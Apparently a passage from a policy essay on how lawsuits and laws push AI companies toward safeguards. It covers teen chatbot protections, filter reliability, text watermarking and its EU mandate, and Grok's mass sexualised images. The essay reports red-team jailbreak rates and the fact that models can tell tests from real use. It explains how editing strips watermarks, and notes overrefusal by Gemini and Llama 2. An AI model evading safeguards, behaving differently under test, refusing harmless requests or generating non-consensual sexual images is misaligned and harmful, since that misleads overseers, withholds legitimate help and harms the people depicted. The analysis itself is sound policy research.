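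OpenAI has partly explained its reasons. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to share its plans sooner. It had announced break reminders three weeks earlier, so it was already working on users' wellbeing, and the suit probably sped up and enlarged that work. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens a year later does not mention any lawsuit.

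The result also depends on the starting date. If the count starts with Garcia's suit, which made the harm at Character.AI public, the company's first response had no lag. If it starts with the Belgian report in March 2023, the company's model for teenagers took 20 months, New York's law 31 and California's 33. Italy's data protection authority had already used existing law in February 2023, when it ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of an age check. Makers of other companion apps could have taken this as a warning, but Character.AI did not build its model for teenagers until almost two years later.

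### A safeguard that a buyer can remove

Character.AI's bankruptcy has tested whether its voluntary limits will last. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause.

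Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general intervened. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) sets out their concern that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They also worried about who would get years of private conversations, many about users' mental health. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard sale contract the company later drafted omitted all nine conditions the attorneys general wanted.

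On 2 December 2026 the company named an investment vehicle, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the app. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to the company's safety standards. A judge still had to approve the sale. California's duties on suicide and self-harm will apply to any owner that serves Californians, but SB 243 would not stop a new owner from reopening chat to teenagers.

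The sale also limits what future claimants can recover. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means a buyer does not inherit the seller's debts. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and Disney is paying $20 million for a licence and some other assets. These payments total $44.7 million, but the company owes more than $50 million. A start-up that can go bankrupt has less to fear from a large damages award than a company like Google, so lawsuits may put less pressure on small companies.

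### How well the filters work

Filters have improved since 2022, but they still fail in ways that matter for the people in these lawsuits. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as the effects of safety training weaken. That October it reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 9% because OpenAI chose hard cases, but the company also wrote the test and decided what counted as a good answer.

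Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in 2025 with 30 questions about suicide, asking each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but all three were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics. Such refusals, like library filters that block health sites, could frustrate someone looking for reliable information.

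The best evidence on stronger filters comes from tests involving weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers that check both the question and the answer for dangerous chemical and biological content. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the safeguards, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers on. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computing power needed by almost 24%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants passed all eight levels within a week.

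Determined attackers therefore still get through, but they have to work harder. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which is a reason for caution about all such results.

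Overblocking has fallen as well. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused well over a third of them, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%. Developers have since learned to base refusals more on a request's meaning than on alarming words.

Errors in age estimation are different because they affect every conversation a person has. A child mistaken for an adult loses all the teenage protections, and an adult mistaken for a child loses access to legitimate material. Adults can correct the error by proving their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, and never the identity document or selfie. Even so, some adults will have to give up some privacy by showing Persona their face or passport to use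 a chatbot normally.

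## Watermarks for AI-generated content

A provenance signal is a mark or signed record showing that content came from an AI system. Unlike a chatbot filter, it doesn't block the content. It can show a voter that a candidate's speech is synthetic, or a teacher that a chatbot wrote an essay. Most of the people who benefit have no relationship with the AI company, while its paying customers often want their work to look human. If companies wait for legal pressure before adding safeguards, marking should have spread slowly until a law required it.

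Watermarking also tests whether laws cause companies to adopt safeguards better than most other safeguards do, because the same company can use the same tool both where a law requires it and where none does.

### Signed records and embedded marks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group founded in 2021, publishes a standard for signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. Programs that follow it attach a digitally signed record of how they made or edited the file. Altering the record breaks the signature, but anyone can delete the record, and it often disappears by accident when someone takes a screenshot, converts the file or uploads it to a social network.

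An embedded watermark is a change to the content itself, such as a slight shift in an image's pixels that software can recognise and people can't see. It can survive a screenshot, but it holds much less information than a signed record, and usually only the company that added it can supply a detector.

OpenAI uses both C2PA records and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, on images because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it has attached C2PA records since 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. Anyone can upload an image to OpenAI's tool to check for these signals. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive because someone may have removed them.

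### Aaronson's scheme for text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because copied and pasted text has no file to store a record in and no pixels to alter. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then working at OpenAI, described a way to do this in 2022.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and normally a random number settles the choice. (Strictly, it chooses tokens, which are chunks of text averaging about three quarters of a word.) Aaronson's scheme replaces the random number:

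1. The company chooses a secret key.
2. For each candidate word, a formula combines the key, the few preceding words and the candidate into a number *r* between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but anyone with the key can calculate it again.
3. The software raises each *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word.
4. The model uses the word with the largest result.

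Suppose a sentence begins "The soup was", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 and "salty" 0.4. The key gives "hot" an *r* of 0.5 and "salty" an *r* of 0.8. The score for "hot" is 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and the score for "salty" is 0.8^(1/0.4), or about 0.57. The model writes "salty", even though "hot" was more probable.

The power 1/*p* lowers the scores of unlikely words just enough to preserve each word's original probability. A random number between 0 and 1, raised to the power 1/*p*, falls below any value *x* with probability *x*^*p*. For "hot" to win with a score of *x*, "salty" must score less than *x*, which has a probability of *x*^0.4. Integrating 0.6*x*^(−0.4) × *x*^0.4 over all possible scores, from 0 to 1, gives 0.6, so over many different contexts "hot" wins 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

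Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, also uses a key and the preceding words, but runs a knockout tournament among candidate words. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it uses a version of Google's method.

### Why short or rewritten text defeats the test

To test a text, the key holder doesn't need the model or the user's prompt. They calculate *r* for each word from the key and the words before it. In text written without the key, high and low numbers are equally likely, so the average is about 0.5. In marked text the average is higher, because words with high numbers tended to win. If every word came from a choice like "hot" or "salty", the average would be about 0.66. (Aaronson's own test gives extra weight to numbers close to 1, but the principle is the same.)

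A short text can reach a high average by luck. About one in 25 human-written texts with 10 words would average 0.66 or more, compared with fewer than one in ten million of those with 100 words.

The watermark is much harder to detect in real text, where the model often has no choice of word. After "2 + 2 =", for example, it writes "4" whatever that word's *r*, so the word provides no evidence. Suppose one word in four offers a choice like the one about the soup and the others offer none. The expected average then falls to 0.54. About one human-written text in 12 would reach that over 100 words, and about one in 400 over 400 words. A watermark is therefore weaker in mathematics, code and factual prose, where the model has fewer choices, than in an essay.

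Even partial editing can weaken a watermark considerably. If each number depends on a word and the four before it, changing one word can spoil five numbers. When someone changes a quarter of the words at random, a number survives only if all five of its words do, which happens about 24% of the time (0.75^5). The excess over 0.5 shrinks to about a quarter of its original size, and the key holder would need a text about 18 times as long to be equally sure. A complete rewrite or a translation by someone else's software removes the watermark entirely.

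OpenAI's published tests of its current method, textGrain, show a similar pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. When a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17%.

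### A tool that stayed unreleased

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), updated on 4 August, explains why the company had not released them. OpenAI reported that the method was highly accurate and withstood local edits, but that people could defeat it by transforming the whole text. The watermark might also stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag many unwatermarked passages across a huge volume of text. OpenAI also said it had put images and sound first because it considered them riskier.

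The newspaper also found a commercial reason. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes its account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In a worldwide survey, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT's own users, 69% thought detection would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

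OpenAI's technical objections were reasonable, but they can't fully explain the delay, because the method it has since deployed still fails on rewritten text. The company began attaching signed records to images in early 2024, although anyone can remove those too, and few customers were likely to leave over them.

Google, by contrast, launched SynthID for images in August 2023 and began marking Gemini's text in May 2024, more than two years before any EU duty applied. Before publishing the method in October 2024, it compared ratings for about 20 million Gemini replies and found no significant difference between marked and unmarked ones. Google risked less than OpenAI because it released no public detector when it started marking text, so a student who used Gemini ran little risk of getting caught. As the owner of a search engine, it also had its own reasons to recognise machine-written text.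 Still, its decision counts against the claim that companies never deploy such safeguards voluntarily.

The United States relied on promises from companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House that they would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. These commitments may have helped, since OpenAI introduced its image records about half a year later, but they didn't cover text and so gave no company a reason to release a text watermark.

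### Labelling becomes a legal duty

China acted first, with rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. They required providers to mark AI-generated content and to label it visibly where it might mislead people. More detailed rules, issued in March 2025 and applied from that September, require providers to add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users what they find. A provider can omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record for six months.

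The EU took much longer. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required people to disclose deepfakes, but the duty on AI companies to mark everything their systems generate was added later, after ChatGPT's launch. Both duties are in Article 50 of the final Act. Paragraph 2 requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark text, images, sound and video in a machine-detectable form. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. Paragraph 4 requires anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The same duty applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

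Article 50 applied from 2 August 2026, 64 months after the proposal, but the practical instructions came very late:

- The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June, as Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, records. That was 53 days before the duty began.
- Its guidelines on Article 50 followed on 20 July, and according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, they aren't binding.
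- The amendments that gave existing systems more time appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The same amendments banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent.

The code is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on it to prove compliance, while a company that doesn't must show that its own method is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories generally have to use more than one kind of mark, but a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. The law firm Freshfields notes that text of under 200 tokens needs no mark. Companies that break the marking duty face fines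 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Unlike the Clean Air Act, the duty didn't force companies to develop new technology. Aaronson had described his watermarking scheme almost four years before the duty applied, and Google was already using a similar one. The law gave companies a reason to use the method.

### One law, two companies

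Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are marking text because of the AI Act, but they applied the law differently. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its new models mark text wherever the company offers them, including through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many of its older models, although it may be unreliable in some of them if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the marking off and interprets the change as compliance rather than a new feature.

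On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that ChatGPT would begin watermarking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default.

| | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
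|---|---|---|---|
| Text marking begins | May 2024 | August 2026, with new models | From October 2026 |
| Where | Not limited to the EU | Worldwide | EU only |
| EU duty in force at the time? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stated reason | To help people identify AI content | The AI Act | The AI Act |
| Who can test a text | Selected testers, from 2025 | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and schools | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

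OpenAI's rollout of text watermarks is unusually strong evidence that a law caused a company to deploy a safeguard. The company had a working watermark by about 2023, left it unused for some three years, and then marked ChatGPT's text by default only where a statute required it. OpenAI says the regional approach lets it learn from real use, which may be true, but a company that only wanted a trial had no particular reason to choose the 27 countries where the duty applies.

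California's law on marking AI content took effect in the same week as the EU's. It covers images, video and sound but not text. The United States has no federal requirement, according to the think tank CEPA. OpenAI's coverage therefore has much the same gap as the law.

The same comparison between countries would miss the AI Act's effect on Anthropic, because Claude's text carries a watermark in both Paris and Chicago. Anthropic says that it marks text to comply with the Act, and does so worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the marking by region. It is still looking at other approaches, so the worldwide coverage may not last. For now, Americans who read Claude's text benefit from a European law, much as furniture buyers across the United States got California's flammability standard.

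Willison argued in 2024 that a watermark was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could use a rival without one. No single company could solve this problem, but the law helped. OpenAI's users in the EU now have much less reason to switch to another large chatbot, because its maker faces the same rule. They can still run an open-weight model on their own computer and leave out the watermark, which is added as the model chooses its words.

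### What image generators did before the duty applied

Text watermarks are new, so the best evidence on how widely companies mark content comes from images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before Article 50 applied. They asked each generator for at least two images, a harmless one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files and the companies' documentation for marks.

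The study found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of those marked only some images. The most common kind was metadata, which is easy to remove, in 12 systems. Only eight used an invisible watermark. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked images, compared with 11 of the other 40, which mostly built an app on someone else's model. Marks did not automatically carry over from the model's developer to these apps.

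Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on the deepfake, but five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying. The other four (8% of all systems) had a label that users couldn't remove. Apps that charge users to remove a label have a financial reason not to make labels compulsory.

Rijsbosch and colleagues may have missed some hidden watermarks, because they could detect one only if its developer had published a detector and otherwise relied on documentation. Some of the companies without visible labels blocked images of Trump entirely, which arguably protects people better than a label would. Even so, most generators were clearly not marking images voluntarily nearly two years after the White House commitments. The few large companies that had made or joined such promises did fairly well, while the many small companies did badly.

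The small companies may also be the hardest to regulate. Of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues chose through Google and Apple's App Store, only three had a provider in an EU country. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, but an authority may struggle to collect a fine from an app maker with no office in the EU. App stores could reach these companies more easily by refusing to list apps that don't mark their images.

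A watermark also does little unless someone checks for it. In a 2025 test, journalists at Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on large social platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Platforms have a reason not to label such content. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated.

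### False accusations

The most serious objection to text watermarks is that they may lead teachers or employers to accuse innocent people. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, 100 of them written entirely by a watermarked chatbot. At OpenAI's detection rate for 400-token psychology passages, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900, so about one accused student in 12 would be innocent. If the students who cheated each changed a quarter of the words, and detection fell to 17%, more than a third of the accused would be innocent, and a teacher who treated the result as proof would do a lot of harm.

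A stricter threshold would involve the same trade-off as in a chatbot filter. Watermarks do have an advantage over tools that guess from style, because their false positives come from chance and so shouldn't fall more heavily on people with a plain or foreign-sounding style. OpenAI released a style-based tool in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later. It had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

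A correct result can also mislead. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic warned that the detector may find a mark in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Lightly proofread text usually contains too little of Claude's wording to detect, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. If someone drafts an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the result could look exactly like an essay Claude wrote. OpenAI's worry about non-native speakers was well founded, and better statistics won't solve the problem.

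Both companies have responded by restricting who can use their text detectors. This prevents many false accusations, but ordinary readers still have no way to check whether a chatbot wrote a product review. The safeguard for text is therefore deployed but not yet very useful to most of the people it should inform.

### Weak detection and worse writing

The figures for edited text support the complaint that a watermark is easy to remove. Defenders can answer that most people won't bother, just as most DVD buyers never looked for copying software. The watermark is also easier to detect in the output of a network of fake accounts than in a single edited essay, which is close to the worst case. Such a network may post thousands of comments, and a key holder who suspects that one operator controls the accounts can test them all together as one large sample.

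Weak coverage could also do harm, because people who get used to seeing labels on AI images may assume that an unlabelled image is genuine. That would have been a bad assumption in 2025, when 31 of 50 generators left no detectable mark.

Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to letting anything but meaning influence the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them. Aaronson's arithmetic supports her, since each word keeps the probability the model gave it and the choice would have been random anyway. Critics have a stronger case when they complain that Claude's users have no choice about the watermark.

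### Whether deepfakes are the right target

Another objection is that governments have overestimated the danger. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. On this view, requiring marks on every AI-generated image and paragraph would be a large response to a fairly small part of the problem.

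Supporters can reply that these figures concern elections, where journalists and rival campaigns look for fakes. A person who gets a call from a supposed grandson asking for bail money has nobody to check the voice. That is a good argument for watermarking AI-generated voices, although the watermark helps only if the phone or the bank checks for it during the call. It is a weaker argument for watermarking text, since scammers wrote convincing lies before chatbots existed.

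Marking a deepfake as AI-generated hardly helps if it does harm even when people know it is fake. A woman whose classmates pass around a fake nude image of her is humiliated even if every copy is labeled. A label on a fake speech can undo much of the harm, because that harm depends on people believing the speech is real.

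## Sexual images made without consent

A label does little for the person in a fake nude image, so the useful safeguards are those that stop people from making or spreading it. Speed matters more here than for most AI harms because classmates or strangers can spread the image within hours. The victim is rarely a customer of the company whose software made the image, so the externality argument implies that safeguards will arrive slowly. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people, which provided an unusually clear test of that prediction.

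### Matching known images

Engineers first tackled the spread of existing pictures. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to find known photographs of child sexual abuse. It works roughly like this:

1. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it to a standard size and divides it into a grid.
2. It measures how the brightness changes within each square and saves the results as a list of numbers, the picture's fingerprint.
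3. It compares this fingerprint with those of images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal.
4. If the numbers are close enough, the platform can block the picture and report it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a known image has the fingerprint 12, 40, 7, 33 and a smaller copy has 12, 41, 7, 32. The differences add up to 2, which is under a threshold of 10, so the software finds a match. For a different picture with the fingerprint 30, 5, 22, 9, the differences add up to 92, so it finds no match. The method therefore misses every new image, because its fingerprint isn't on the list of known images. An image generator can produce a different picture each time someone asks, so fingerprinting one fake doesn't help the software detect the next.

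Facebook began using PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool, in 2011, although American law did not require platforms to search for child sexual abuse material. They had to report it only once they knew about it, which is still the rule, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), reported in January that its enforcement had led some services used to distribute this material to adopt image matching, more than 15 years after PhotoDNA became available.

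Adults whose former partners had published intimate photographs of them also waited a long time for the same protection. A company needed a fingerprint of the picture first, and in a 2017 trial Facebook asked people to send it their intimate photographs for this purpose. StopNCII, which a British victims' helpline launched with Meta in December 2021, instead makes the fingerprint on the victim's device and shares only the fingerprint with participating companies. Google did not announce until September 2025 that it would use these fingerprints in its search engine. The tool still works only if the victim knows about the picture and has a copy.

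### From the first deepfakes to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was using machine learning to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the main forum for these videos about eight weeks later. In June 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nude images, withdrew it a day after Motherboard reported on it. Both responses were quick, but the software kept circulating.

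| Date | Event | Months since the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Press reports deepfake pornography | 0 |
| July 2019 | Virginia's law covers fake intimate images | 19 |
| January 2020 | Californian victims can sue | 25 |
| December 2021 | StopNCII launches | 48 |
| May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed | 89 |
| May 2026 | American platforms must remove images within 48 hours | 101 |
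| December 2026 | EU bans nudifier apps | 108 |

Virginia moved fairly quickly because its legislature only had to extend an existing offence, publishing intimate photographs without consent, to cover fakes. Most other states later passed their own laws. Congress took much longer to start, but it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act within 11 months of its introduction in June 2024. The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-generated. It gave platforms a year to set up a removal process.

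Over these years, a growing share of the victims were not celebrities. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan in which people who weren't celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets of AI undressing, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. A teenager whose classmate uses one of these tools usually can't hire lawyers or interest journalists the way an actress can, so neither lawsuits nor bad publicity put much pressure on the tool's maker.

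### Grok in January 2026

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces a simple feature for editing images with Grok |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
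| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation |
| 8–9 January | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation, and X announces wider blocks |

On 14 January, X announced two measures. Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user anywhere. X would also block users from generating such images of real people through Grok on the network, but only where the images were illegal.

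The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, was one of two organisations that estimated how many images Grok had made by then. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

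*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a more conservative estimate, putting the share at 41% or more. The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) |
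| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Estimate | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |
| Average per day | 273,000 | 200,000 |
| Average per week | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |

With a sample of 20,000, CCDH's total has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way, though its figure for children could be off by roughly a fifth in either direction. The definition matters more than sampling error, because CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes pictures much milder than a fake nude. Neither estimate accounts for consent, and some users were surely editing pictures of themselves, as Musk was. CCDH also has a history with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. Even the newspaper's lower figure, however, implies that each week of delay meant well over a million more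 sexualised images of women.

At these rates, even Ofcom's four-day deadline, extremely short for a regulator, left time for 800,000 to 1.1 million more images. A company can switch off a feature much faster than that, but X took eight days from Musk's post to impose its first limit and two weeks to announce the wider blocks. Engineering difficulty doesn't convincingly explain the wait, because disabling image editing would have worked at once. Filters weren't a new idea either. Mai and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services for nude images, and safeguards at about 30% of them blocked the request.

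### Whether law or publicity prompted the fix

Publicity alone may not explain why X acted before any regulator had found that it had broken the law, because the attention was good for business at first. On 6 January, X's head of product posted that the network had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he didn't mention the images. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount in *Csam stories* that Musk had joined in, replying "perfect" when Grok put his own face on a bikini picture.

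Limiting access to paying users also fits the publicity explanation better than the legal one. This sharply reduced the number of images, but an illegal image is still illegal when a subscriber makes it. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

The blocks of 14 January look more like a response to law, because X varied its rules by country and explicitly tied the difference to legality. People were angry in many countries, including those with weak laws, so a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to do this. OpenAI similarly decided to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU, although X acted during a scandal and under several kinds of pressure at once.

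The blocks also left gaps. On 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's own app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. X may have cared mainly about what the public could see. The gaps could also reflect British law. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but doesn't cover some chatbots that talk to one person at a time. Grok's app may not be exempt, because the exemption excludes chatbots that can generate pornography. The legal duties were probably least settled for the least visible parts of the product, so we can't tell from the gaps whether public attention or the law mattered more.

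Most likely, publicity made X act and the law influenced where the blocks applied. The law could influence X so quickly because the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Act also requires a company to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Ofcom is investigating whether X complied with its duty to assess these risks. If X had taken that duty seriously, it might have prevented the episode.

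### Slow rulings and quicker side effects

Ofcom acted quickly in January, but nine months later its investigation into X was still open, without even a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026, updated 14 October). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and planned another update before the end of the year.

During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified adult age could, under certain conditions, see pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to Grok, but the fix shows that an investigation can lead to a safeguard long before a ruling.

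The European Commission also began investigating X in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and the UK's data protection regulator began its own investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes. The UK Parliament had made it a crime in June 2025 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the offence took effect only in February 2026, after the scandal.

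Victims have sued xAI, and police have arrested people for using Grok to make images of child sexual abuse, in some cases after reports from X. By July xAI was suing a user it accused of evading its filters. Masnick and colleagues object to this coming from a company that faces lawsuits over the same images, but suing abusers may deter a few of them.

### How the 48-hour rule works

Since 19 May 2026, a person who finds an intimate image of themselves on an American platform has been able to demand its removal. The request must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and include a signature and contact details. According to the National Law Review, the platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. If it doesn't, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission through a dedicated website.

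A platform can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). A company that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million, so a working system for handling complaints would be worth its cost. The day after the removal duty began, the FTC also wrote to 12 nudifier sites warning them to comply, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC complained in the letters that the sites offered no way to request removal, but the letters were not formal findings.

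The rule works better for a single image on a large, cooperative platform than for images produced in bulk. Grok was producing 400,000 to 550,000 sexualised pictures every 48 hours, the time the law allows for removing one. Platforms must also look for copies, but this relies on the same kind of matching as PhotoDNA, so a slightly different fake of the same woman may need a new request. The Act applies to nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not have covered most pictures of women in bikinis even if it had been in force in January.

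A nudifier site that sends the picture only to the user who asked for it may have nothing public to remove under the Take It Down Act. The Act can also lead platforms to remove too much. Civil liberties groups such as EFF warned Congress that platforms with two days to decide would remove lawful material, because the Act gives them little reason to keep it up and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting.

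The EU has no fixed deadline for removing such images. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 who were "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography", including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That count includes search results for pages that may never have had any images. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The study also found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that the EU's strictest platform rules don't cover. A 48-hour deadline alone would not help much there.

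### Banning the tools

Because removal comes after the harm, legislators have turned to regulating the tools that generate the images. The European Commission was initially doubtful. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued to members of the Parliament that existing law already addressed much of the problem, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the Digital Services Act governs platforms and search engines, and a stand-alone nudifier site may be neither.

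EU legislators agreed on a ban on 7 May 2026, about four months after the Grok episode, and it applied from 2 December. They were quick partly by luck, because the Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 for other reasons, and the ban could be added to a bill already under discussion. The ban covers systems made to produce intimate images without consent and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters for general-purpose products such as Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

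*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm that they had consent. In a test with a realistic AI-generated photograph, none of the sites rejected the image because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free.

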